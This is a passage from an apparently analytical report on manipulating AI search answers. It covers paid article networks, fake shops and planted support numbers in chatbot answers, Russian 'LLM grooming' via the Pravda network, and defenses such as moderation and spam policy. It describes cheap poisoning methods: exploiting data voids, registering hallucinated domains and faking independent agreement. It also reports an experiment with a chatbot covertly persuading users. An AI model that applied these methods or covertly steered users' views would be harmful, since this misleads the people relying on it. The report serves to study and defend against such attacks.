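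*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of GEO. The studies show that changing a page can affect how a model uses it after retrieving it. None shows a lasting effect, across several AI tools, on whether a page gets found or on what people then do.

### The king of road bikes

The bicycle campaign shows how a phrase from paid articles can end up in an AI answer. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 network accounts published 1,185 articles naming the client's brand, 896 of which were rankings. Many described a supposedly traditional order of bicycle makers, "one king and four queens", with the client as king.

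When the team asked for a ranking of road-bike brands, Wenxin repeated this hierarchy in two of three runs. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 mentioned the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. Gemini also repeated the hierarchy, citing a network article on Bilibili. Google's AI Overviews instead named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

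This is stronger evidence than the naming rates because the phrase is distinctive enough to work almost like a marker, but it still doesn't identify the source. Wenxin cited one page on a car website outside the team's map of the network. That page shared a 2,630-character passage with a network article, and either could have copied the other.

Paid articles seem less able to hide bad news that is already on record. Ulvexa has no such record for an AI tool to find, but a regulator had penalized a stock-advice firm in the network. When the team asked whether that firm was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned the penalty, even though some cited an article defending the firm.

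### Renting the network

A low-budget attacker can't build a network of 2,000 accounts but can rent a small part of one. At the $1.08 per post that Liu and colleagues paid, the 1,185 bicycle articles would cost about $1,300. At 30 yuan each, within the range that Chinese journalists report, they would cost about $5,200. The price the brand actually paid is unknown, and these estimates exclude planning and monitoring. Still, they suggest that even a campaign lasting more than two years might cost only thousands of dollars. The whole network's output would cost about $500,000 at the lower price.

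Paid promotion seems to work better where there is less competition. The $14 order got an invented term into an answer to a question about that term, where there was nothing else to cite. The network's clients want AI tools to pick them from a crowded market, and some hardly ever appear even after years of publishing. A seller who only needs favorable answers about the name "Ulvexa" could reasonably start with the cheap order. One who wants Ulvexa recommended to every parent asking about children's supplements would probably need a sustained campaign, and even that might not work.

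### Marketing or manipulation

Much of this is arguably ordinary marketing. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) treats GEO as an extension of good SEO that involves measuring and improving how AI tools represent a brand. Companies have long paid people to write about them. AI tools also leave out many large, established brands when people ask about a category, so a company may have an honest reason to publish clearer information about itself. Wen and colleagues say promoting products this way is not inherently harmful. A client may not know how its agency distributes the articles.

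Paid promotion can be called manipulation mainly because it is concealed, and less because its claims are false. Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable, so *GEOHunter* counts an unlabeled paid article as covert advertising even if every word is true. The Star reports that Xie Yongjiang, a law professor in Beijing, calls GEO content "stealth advertising". Martinez suggests judging an optimized page by whether it is truthful, keeps its original meaning, discloses what it is and contains no hidden instructions.

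This network's clearest failure is its lack of disclosure. Readers of an accurate article on a company's own website can see who is speaking, but the same article posted on 188 accounts, some of them posing as news outlets or experts, misleads both readers and the AI model about how many independent sources agree. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, that kind of false agreement was among the most effective attacks. The promotion is deceptive even if the goods are ordinary. Rewriting a company's own pages so that an AI tool describes its products correctly is different, though the same agencies may sell both services. *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026) describes China's new voluntary GEO standards, which also try to separate legitimate work from manipulation.

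*AI给你的标准答案，可能是商家花钱买来的* (王, 黄 and colleagues, 2026) quotes the law professor Zhao Jingwu, who says that officials struggle to treat GEO posts as advertisements because the posts often look like customer reviews and mix sales talk with other material. The reporters also approached several GEO services undercover in the fall of 2026. Many stressed that content should be truthful, but when asked about health supplements, some said that the client didn't need to supply any of the usual paperwork and that there was no legal risk.

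## Fraud: fake shops and false support numbers

Unlike the Ulvexa seller, a fraudster who copies an existing brand doesn't have to make people curious about a name they have never heard. The brand's customers already ask where to buy its shoes or how to call its support line.

The fraudster also needs less from the AI tool's answer than a client of a GEO service, who wants the tool to prefer its product to its rivals' and whose shoppers may still compare prices afterward. The fraudster succeeds if the tool presents a false number as, for example, an airline's, because someone who asks for the airline's number wants only one and will probably dial it, perhaps within a minute.

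Fraud can pay even if it rarely works. Unlike a brand, a fraudster doesn't need to appear in most answers, because any customer who gets the wrong number will do. If 10,000 people a month asked an AI tool how to contact a certain bank, and one answer in 200 contained the fraudster's number, 50 people would see it. In a University of Virginia article, Zach Edwards of the security company Silent Push gives the example of a small luxury brand that suddenly hears from customers who each lost $1,000 to an impostor. One such loss would pay for about 200 domains at the average price of $4.71 that ICANN reported for phishing domains.

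The main obstacle for a scammer is the company's own website, which AI search should favor over any copy. There is little protection when people ask for something the company doesn't have, such as a phone line, a shop in their country or, after a bankruptcy, a website. Each of these is a small data void, a topic with little reliable information, attached to a well-known name.

There is good evidence that scam pages have appeared in AI answers, some evidence that people wrote those pages to influence AI search, and very little evidence that anyone lost money as a result. News reports on this kind of fraud often merge these three claims.

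### Shopping questions about 151 brands

The largest test of fake shops comes from Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset, and collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that one question was which websites are best for buying the brand. Others were about international shipping and regional sites.

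Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. The next table shows how the answers presented these sites. The last column is calculated from the overall rate.

| What the answer did with the risky site | Share of answers with a risky site | Per 1,000 answers of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended it as a place to shop | 57% | about 51 |
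| Included it without comment | 34% | about 31 |
| Warned the shopper away | 9% | about 8 |

About one answer in 20 recommended a risky site. ChatGPT gave a warning in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. If the three tools answered the same number of questions, Gemini and Perplexity together gave a warning in only a few percent of such answers.

Podqi's "risky" category covers more than fraud. It includes shops that impersonate a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains with nothing to buy, according to Antipov's *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (2026). Focal News's *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) gives a Podqi figure of more than 18% for "fraudulent or invalid" websites. This is about twice the overall rate above, perhaps because "invalid" includes links that don't work.

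Risky addresses were most common in answers to questions about regional sites and international delivery, appearing in 16% of them. Sometimes the tools made up a regional shop for a brand that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy store and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones. Both results fit the idea that fraudsters do best where a company has published little, but Podqi didn't measure how much each company had published.

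The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, perhaps because the AI companies blocked some sites or the search results changed. A rate that moves this much in a month is a poor guide to the following year. Podqi also wrote the questions itself, so 9% is not the share of real shoppers who see a risky site. The test didn't measure how many people clicked or paid.

### Brands without a website

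In June 2026 the British scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned shops in ChatGPT's shopping results for the retailers Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), which draws on a report in the Guardian, describes sites that copied the retailers' designs and offered discounts of up to 80%. Such sites steal shoppers' payment details and never deliver the order.

The shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the clothing chain Next took it over. It no longer has its own website, but people still look for its products. Anna Jones of Ask Silver thinks the scammers are taking advantage of this. The missing website can't be the whole explanation, because Dunelm still has an official site.

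Jones also suggested that someone may have "poisoned" the language model behind ChatGPT. Ordinary web search is a simpler explanation, since the clones would be among the few sites that seem to sell the brand. OpenAI's response also suggests that search was the cause. According to Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Are Being Hijacked by Scammers*, a ChatGPT representative said the company had removed the fraudulent sites from its search index, which would not affect a false claim in the model's training data.

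A fraudster can also buy an address that AI tools already recommend. Podqi counted abandoned domains because an old answer could send shoppers to a scam once a criminal owns the address. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes the security company's 2025 test of AI assistants that didn't browse the web. Of the websites the assistants gave for a brand, 34% didn't belong to it, and many of those were unregistered or unused addresses that the models had made up.

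Registering a domain that an AI tool has made up may be the cheapest attack of all, since the attacker needs no articles, accounts or search ranking. But it works only if the tool keeps giving the same wrong address, and tools that search the web should be less likely to invent one. Netcraft expects attackers to rely more on getting their own pages into search results.

### Phishing pages

Netcraft's newer test, from June 2026, looked for pages that criminals already controlled. The company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to log in to the websites of several of the world's largest banks and retailers. The tools gave 2,905 answers containing 20,706 links. Roughly 50 answers (1.7%) included malicious links, and roughly 58 of all the links (0.28%) were malicious.

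Answers had seven links on average, so a user who got a malicious link usually got several safe ones too. But the malicious link could come first, as it did in one Copilot answer, where it led to a copy of Wells Fargo's login page at a misspelled address.

Netcraft's rate is much lower than Podqi's, but the two tests don't contradict each other. Netcraft counted only malicious links and asked about very large companies, while Podqi also counted counterfeits and dead domains and asked about small brands too. Perplexity did worst in both tests.

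In one of Netcraft's cases, an AI tool recommended a fake shop to someone who asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store chain. Kohl's has a well-known site, so missing information can't explain all of the cases.

Netcraft interprets its results as a sign that criminals are using GEO, but the links alone don't show this. A page that copies a bank's login screen contains the bank's name and the words "log in", so it would match the question even if its maker planned only to email the link. To show that someone was targeting AI search, a researcher needs evidence of how the page was written or where else the same material appeared.

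### Planted phone numbers

Evidence of intent is stronger for phone numbers, because researchers can search for the same number across many sites. The security company Aurascape (2025) described a campaign that planted false reservation and support numbers for airlines. The scammers filled YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews with airline names, phrases such as "customer care" and the same few numbers. They often used a question-and-answer format that a language model can easily quote. According to Gizmodo, such numbers appeared in Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

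Part of that campaign was beyond a low-budget attacker as defined here. Anyone with an account can write a Yelp review, but the scammers also put files on hacked government and university websites, which takes either technical skill or a supplier who has already broken in.

In a campaign called Dark Sourcery, reported in September 2026, scammers published large numbers of posts, PDF files, reviews and fake support pages optimized for both search engines and AI. Israeli security researchers found attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), which relies on the magazine Israel Defense.

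A traveler who asks an AI search tool how to change a flight might get the number of a fake call center. The operator offers to make the change but asks for card details or charges far more than the airline would. Overcharging may be harder to recognize as fraud, because a customer who gets the new ticket may think the airline has high fees.

The scammers targeted 374 brands, but AI tools did not necessarily give out false support numbers for all of them. NEWSru.co.il says only that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews could do so in some cases, and it gives no rate.

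The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misinformation of this kind falls outside its vulnerability reporting program. OpenAI closed the report because the model's answers vary too much for anyone to reproduce the results consistently. Requiring consistent reproduction is reasonable for software bugs but works badly for fraud. If a false number appeared in one answer out of 50, most attempts to reproduce it would fail, but it could still reach many customers.

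### Loan hotlines in Indonesia

*Poisoning the Algorithm*, by the security blogger hrtywhy, describes a small operation in Indonesia that targeted people trying to cancel an online loan. The scammers posted on community forums, including some unrelated to lending, such as those of Google Support and Spotify. A typical thread looked like a discussion among borrowers, in which several accounts gave the same "customer service" number for a lender.

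The threads ranked between second and fourth in Google's ordinary results, and Google's AI answers repeated some of their content. People who called reached someone who posed as the lender and asked for their loan number, national ID or payment details.

hrtywhy collected two weeks of posts from one forum. The four busiest accounts had written at least 81 posts and replies. Eleven phone numbers appeared 55 times in total, and the four most common accounted for 39 of those. Some of the numbers were already labeled with terms such as "scammer" in a database where phone users report suspicious callers. This is strong evidence that someone planted the numbers to defraud people. One person could write 81 short posts in a few days, and accounts on such forums are usually free.

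There is less evidence that the scammers were thinking of AI. They stuffed their posts with search terms and linked them to each other, which are old methods for climbing Google's rankings. hrtywhy also describes cloaking, in which a site shows harmless text to crawlers and the phone number only to human visitors, which would tend to keep the number out of AI answers. The scammers may have aimed at ordinary search and reached the AI answers as a side effect. If so, a fraudster may not need special knowledge of AI tools.

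### Planted or just wrong

A wrong number in an AI answer doesn't prove that anyone planted it. The marketing agency Seer Interactive checked the phone numbers that AI tools gave for various brands and found that Gemini was right 89% of the time and ChatGPT 68% (*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*). If scammers had planted even half of ChatGPT's wrong numbers, a large share of calls to the numbers it gives would reach fake call centers, which seems unlikely. Most of the errors are probably old numbers or numbers for the wrong department.

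Both kinds of error can occur together. In autumn 2025, Tech Edition (2025) looked at three phone numbers that Google's AI results gave for Swiggy, an Indian food delivery company. One was a real Swiggy number for restaurants and other partners that want to join the service. The other two did not appear in any official directory.

Some widely repeated warnings rest on inference. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) says the numbers in Google's AI Overviews were "likely" published on obscure sites beside the names of large companies. AARP, the American organization for older people, warns that scammers design fake shops to appeal to AI, citing a single security researcher. Both claims are plausible, especially given the planted airline numbers, but neither source documents a new case.

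### Evidence of losses

One of the three Swiggy numbers also appears in a misled customer's complaint on an Indian consumer website. The complaint is some of the best evidence of a victim, but the customer could have found the number through an ordinary search rather than an AI tool.

A Tom's Guide writer reports learning about fake stores "the hard way" while shopping with ChatGPT. The writer lists warning signs and calls one of them, a store that turns up only through AI, perhaps the biggest lesson. This is one person's experience and doesn't show how common the problem is.

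No police force or regulator appears to have published a figure for money lost through AI search. Louise Baxter, who leads the scams team at Britain's National Trading Standards, told the Guardian that scam sites in AI results were "worrying", but gave no figure. iDrop News's *FBI Says ‘Take a Beat’ — And Don’t Trust AI Search for Numbers* connects planted helplines with the FBI's general advice to pause before responding to a possible scam, but that advice includes no count of cases.

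Most of the figures come from companies that sell protection or checking services, including Podqi, Netcraft, Aurascape and Ask Silver. These companies have a reason to look for alarming examples and choose broad definitions. Their figures may still be accurate, and Netcraft's 1.7% is modest, but an independent test with a published list of questions and sites would be more convincing.

Even the police would find it hard to count losses. A victim may remember the call but not where the number came from, and the AI tool may give a different answer when an investigator repeats the question. Fraud report forms could include a question about whether an AI tool supplied the link or number. AI companies could learn more by checking how often users clicked on links that later turned out to be fraudulent. Calls to fraudulent numbers would be harder to track, because users can dial a number without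 clicking on anything.

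## Political claims and propaganda

A fraudster profits if one customer believes a false phone number, but someone who wants to change opinions about a war or an election has to reach many people and compete with newspapers, governments and fact-checkers. Cheap publishing should therefore work less well for political claims than for promoting an invented supplement, except on topics that better sources haven't covered. Most of the evidence comes from audits of Russian propaganda, which is not a low-budget operation.

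### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin news sites that started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and found that an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea ran it. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 sites aimed at 49 countries.

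The sites repost material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages, and produce no original reporting. They publish about 10,000 articles a day, but hardly anyone reads them. One of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, and the network's accounts on X had an average of 23 followers.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suggested that the intended readers are machines. It used the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with a claim so that language models absorb it in training or find it when they search. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI". His statement is weak evidence that the tactic works, because propagandists often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

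### Flooding or data voids

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the idea in early 2025. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, including one that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social media app. It asked about each claim in three styles. "Innocent" questions were neutral, "leading" questions assumed that the claim was true, and "malign" questions tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither.

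The 34% includes answers that repeated a claim with a caveat, and a third of the prompts were malign. But some neutral questions also got false answers. Four of the ten chatbots said that fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

The figure also doesn't show that the network caused the false answers. Only 56 answers (12%) linked to one of its false stories. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, but the others could have found the same claims in the Russian outlets that the network copies. At least some of the network's influence came through search. One chatbot quoted a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, which was almost certainly too recent to be in the model's training data, since NewsGuard published its results only two weeks later.

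Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On April 22, 2025, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 each of 13 questions four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used such a link to support a false claim.

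The links appeared only on certain questions:

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that the media had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Claims from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Pravda links appeared only in answers to narrow questions that other media had hardly covered, so Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids. If flooding had worked in general, the links should also have appeared in answers about the broad claims. Copilot gave 104 of the answers and nearly all of the links, so close to a third of its answers must have contained one. The researchers call their study preliminary, and they asked only three broad questions, all on a single day.

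The choice of questions can't explain the whole gap between 34% and 5%. Even if all 21 supporting answers had come from the five questions in NewsGuard's report, the rate on those questions would be only 13%. Alyukov and colleagues also counted an answer only if it confirmed the claim, and they tested fewer chatbots. NewsGuard's report had been online for almost seven weeks by then, so searches for these claims may have found its corrections, as news coverage seems to have corrected the hot-dog hoax.

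The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, argues that unreliable sites are often the only news AI models can read. A network that reposts everything the Kremlin puts out will fill many of these voids without targeting any. Its volume may matter because it covers so many obscure subjects, even if a thousand copies of a claim can't outweigh good reporting on a well-known subject.

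Neither audit isolated the effect of training data, so flooding could still work that way. Waight, Yang and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that state-controlled media in training data influences how models talk about politics. A co-author writes on the website solomonmg that newer models complete phrases from state media much more often than the models in the original study. But those media have the resources of a state.

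### How the questions set the rate

For a 2025 audit, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. It found that 18% of the answers cited sources it linked to the Russian state. The rate varied with the wording of the question, from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for manipulative ones, according to The Insider. The subject mattered more. Questions about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO led to such citations 28.5% of the time, compared with 10% or less for questions about war crimes or refugees.

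Audits from 2026 still disagree widely, and again much of this seems to come from asking different questions. The Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit, deliberately asked about data voids. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%.

The models did not always present the claims they repeated as true. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral found no evidence for the claim in one run but said in another that Russia had taken the village. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers. If GDI asked every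 question eight times, as it did the one about Volnoye, each model's 128 answers came from only 16 questions.

The British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organization under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the claims. Another 31% used them without attribution, and 52% rebutted them.

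The largest audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), found lower rates. It used a system that wrote 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports on Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. On questions about narratives that the Kremlin was promoting, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the narrative, and the rate was lower still on ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

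| Audit | What it asked about | Answers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Claims the Pravda network had spread, some in malign wording | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | A mix of debunked and obscure claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, 2026 | Claims from one propaganda organization | 3,000 | About 17% supported the claim |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim, about 27% as true |
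| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Narratives from propaganda, and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with the narrative |

Greene and Shapiro say that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it was too small. But a small sample only makes an estimate less precise, while selecting questions that are unusually likely to produce failures biases it upward. A large audit can also miss data voids if most of its questions come from widely publicized narratives, which tend to attract rebuttals.

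An audit's result depends heavily on its mix of questions. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims on 70% of questions that fall in a void and on 2% of all others. An accurate audit of this chatbot would report 70% if all its questions fell in a void, 36% if half did, and about 5% if one in twenty did. To know how often real users see such claims, researchers would need the share of real questions that fall in a void, which none of the audits discussed here measured.

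### Political pages that outsiders can write

Citation audits measure how many of the pages cited in political answers an outsider could have written, rather than looking for propaganda. Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, collected 3,861 answers in May 2026 about the policies of five American and eight Japanese parties. They classed a source as "low-barrier" if users or owners can publish there freely, as on a social media platform or a personal website.

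Low-barrier sources received 12.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's citations in the United States and 17.2% in Japan, but at most 0.1% of GPT-5's in either country. The parties' own websites received 67% of GPT-5's citations in the United States and 83% in Japan. Giving the models a progressive or conservative user profile hardly changed the kinds of sources they cited, so a planted page that reaches one side's voters may also reach the other's.

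In the team's 2025 study, *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, low-barrier sources made up about 30% of citations. The two studies used different questions and partly different models, so the later study's lower figures don't prove that AI search has become safer.

Mochizuki and colleagues also conclude that answers about ruling parties are more exposed than answers about opposition parties. In the United States, the ruling Republicans' own sites received only 0.9% of Claude's and Gemini's citations on questions about the party. But most of the citations that replaced them went to organizations with editors, such as news outlets, where a low-budget attacker can't easily post. The study covered only one American ruling party, so the result could also be specific to the Republicans. The comparison group was the Democrats and three minor parties, and little may be written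 about the minor parties' policies outside their own sites.

News outlets that are hard for an attacker to publish in offer no protection if AI tools can't read them. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, notes that leading newspapers usually put their articles behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media is free to read. An AI tool may therefore find almost none of the reporting on a subject that journalists have covered well.

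### From an answer to an opinion

All of these audits examined only the text of an answer or its sources. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured whether a chatbot changed people's minds. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They chose universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, as the topic because few people have fixed opinions about it.

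For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The covert arguments moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, though the true effect on that question could be zero. The open conversation moved support by 21 points.

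Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot seldom had occasion to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even among people who did receive the covert argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

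A planted page would probably have less effect than either. The researchers controlled the chatbot's instructions in every conversation for eight weeks, but a planted page matters only when a user's question leads the AI tool to it. Even then, the model hasn't been instructed to persuade the user or answer their objections on the attacker's behalf, and it may add a warning or present the claim beside better sources.

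People also don't often ask chatbots about politics. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. In about one conversation in 10,000, the user asked for a voting recommendation.

This comparison is indirect, because nobody has measured the effect of a planted page on opinion. Velez and colleagues say that biased sources could have larger effects than their covert instructions did. Someone who asks an AI tool about a rumor gets a whole answer about it, not a passing mention, and may trust the answer more because it cites sources. The experiment also measured opinions about a policy, but a false statement about a polling place could keep someone from voting without changing their opinions.

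### Breaking news and local elections

Planted pages may have more influence when people have urgent questions and few sources, as with breaking news, although Guerra and colleagues didn't test the first hours after an attack or a disaster. An attacker would probably need to post on a public platform in those hours, because a new website takes longer to reach AI tools. More sources also appear quickly once reporters arrive, at least for events they consider important.

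A local election can get little news coverage right up to voting day. A school board candidate may have a short official biography, a social media page and no newspaper coverage, so a single critical article could make up much of what an AI tool finds. Voters may not already have an opinion of the candidate, and a few votes can decide the result.

Even then, the attack would probably change few votes. Take a town with 10,000 voters, and suppose that 5% of them ask an AI tool about a candidate. If a planted page appears in 29% of the answers, the rate for free sites that Guerra's team submitted to Google, 145 people would see it. If one in 20 of those changed their vote, the attacker would gain about seven votes, which would matter only in a very close race. The 5% and one-in-20 figures are invented, and the page might appear less often in answers to a general question about the candidate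 than it did in answers to Guerra's primed questions.

Greene and Shapiro worked with the University of Pennsylvania to test AI models on questions about who could vote in the 2026 US election, and when, where and how. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. An attacker might find it easier to mislead people in languages that AI tools already handle badly, though the test didn't look for manipulation.

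### What a small attacker could copy

A low-budget attacker could not come close to matching the Pravda network, which has published millions of articles over several years and draws on state media and official statements that a private person can't produce. In the Volnoye case, the false claim came from Russia's defense ministry. An AI tool has a legitimate reason to report what a government says about a war, but it would not have that reason to report the same claim from a stranger's website.

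Some of the network's methods are cheap, however. Several of its sites are subdomains of news-pravda.com, so adding another "outlet" doesn't require buying a domain. One person could do the same on a small scale, publishing one story under several outlet names so that they seem to agree. Language models also make translation nearly free, and a claim may face less competition in a less widely used language.

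Another method is to get a page cited on a site that people already trust. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, reports that Wikipedia pages and Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X, cited Pravda articles. It doesn't establish that the network's operators added these links, and some of the notes cited the articles to debunk them. But a small attacker could try to get a single page cited in the same places.

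An attacker would probably gain least from copying the network's volume. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, the network got no links on the widely debunked claims, and in Guerra's experiment a single page was often enough to fill a void. Someone spreading a rumor about a local candidate would therefore do better with a few pages on a question that nobody else has answered than with a thousand articles.

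## How far filters, moderation and law raise the attacker's cost

A defense can be worthwhile even if some planted content gets through, as long as it makes the attack cost more than it earns. The Ulvexa seller spent about $30 on domains, accounts and test runs, so defenses that made the attack ten times as expensive would raise that to $300. That might deter someone promoting a snack shop, but would hardly deter a fraudster who can take $1,000 from one customer. Defenses can also hurt honest users, because measures that remove fake recommendations tend to remove some real ones.

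### Account rules and moderators

An attacker can replace a banned account for about ten cents, the price of verifying a new one by phone. Meeting a follower or karma requirement costs more, unless the attacker rents an established account. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14, and it put four posts on Toutiao, which requires 1,000 followers, within half an hour.

In the network that *GEOHunter* describes, 250 Bilibili accounts had registered under an old numbering scheme but posted nothing until 2024 or later, and 69 became active again after at least a year of silence. Some of these older accounts may have innocent histories. They were a minority of the network, which suggests that Bilibili gave the business little reason to look for old accounts.

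In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers went beyond account rules and stopped accepting new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. The Reddit community has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. In a post that Koebler quotes, the moderators wrote that companies were using the community to influence AI answers. Users can still discuss these topics in weekly megathreads, according to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026).

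One moderator was concerned about agencies that start a popular discussion and then work brand names into it, but did not object to ordinary word of mouth, even from people with a link to a brand. Some campaigns pay real people to post. Moderators now rely largely on recognizing patterns, and the same moderator worried about punishing people who post in good faith.

Megathreads give moderators fewer places to watch. They may also make the community less useful to an attacker, since a thread replaced every week has less time to become a page that searches keep returning. Nobody has measured either effect. The restriction doesn't remove older threads, which AI tools may already have stored, and sellers can move to other communities. It also makes it harder for honest users to find a question about one peptide, which may be in a long thread on all of them.

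Zhang and colleagues didn't test how long a planted comment survives, so that is still unknown. They cite a study of Reddit that found much more community moderation in highly institutionalized communities, while other communities consistently upvoted low-credibility content. An attacker can choose where to post, so the average level of moderation matters less than the level in the least moderated community that AI tools read.

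Hal Triedman, one of Zhang's co-authors, mentioned biometric checks and limits on pasted text to 404 Media as possible measures, without recommending them. Biometric checks would make bulk accounts much more expensive but wouldn't stop brands from paying people to post. They could also drive away honest users who want to discuss their health anonymously.

A platform can also limit which search engines index its posts. In July 2024 Reddit changed its settings so that only Google could index recent posts, PPC Land reports. This narrows a planted comment's reach, but Google, whose AI tools are among the most valuable targets, can still index it, and OpenAI has its own license for Reddit's data.

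### Looking for coordination

As *GEOHunter* recommends, platforms could screen accounts instead of individual posts, using the same signs of coordination that the team used to find the network.

The team found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles. The typical copy appeared 32 minutes after the original, compared with 282 days when the team randomly reassigned the dates. Ordinary writers would rarely produce such a pattern, so it can be a strong signal. But only 14% of the paid articles whose titles the team compared had a near-identical title on another account, so a filter for copied titles would miss most of them.

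Such screening would also catch legitimate publishers. The team's rule matched 51 accounts that turned out to be genuine news outlets carrying sponsored content. Filtering out rankings and buying guides would do more damage. Among the pages that AI tools cited, 86% of those with any possible link to the network had titles typical of these formats, but so did 49% of the rest.

Screening for signs of coordination works best against an agency with hundreds of accounts. A seller who posts about one product from two or three accounts leaves much less evidence of coordination. Screening could therefore raise the price of renting a network of accounts but do little to stop people who write their own posts.

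### Google's spam policy

According to Search Engine Land, before May 2026 Google defined spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into "ranking content highly". The clarified definition also names "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search".

Google's policy already covered much of what a low-budget attacker might do. It prohibits mass-producing pages of little value, reusing an expired domain mainly to exploit its ranking, and posting forum comments with keyword-filled links. It counts lists of phone numbers that add little value as keyword stuffing, a rule that may apply to fake support pages. It also prohibits automated searches to check a page's ranking unless Google has given permission.

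A site that breaks the policy may rank lower or disappear from results. This is a serious threat to an established company, but the Ulvexa seller would lose only a domain that cost about $5 and wait perhaps two days for Google to index the next one. The seller would lose more if they had paid for an old domain. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, an old domain got pages into Gemini's answers far more often than a free site did.

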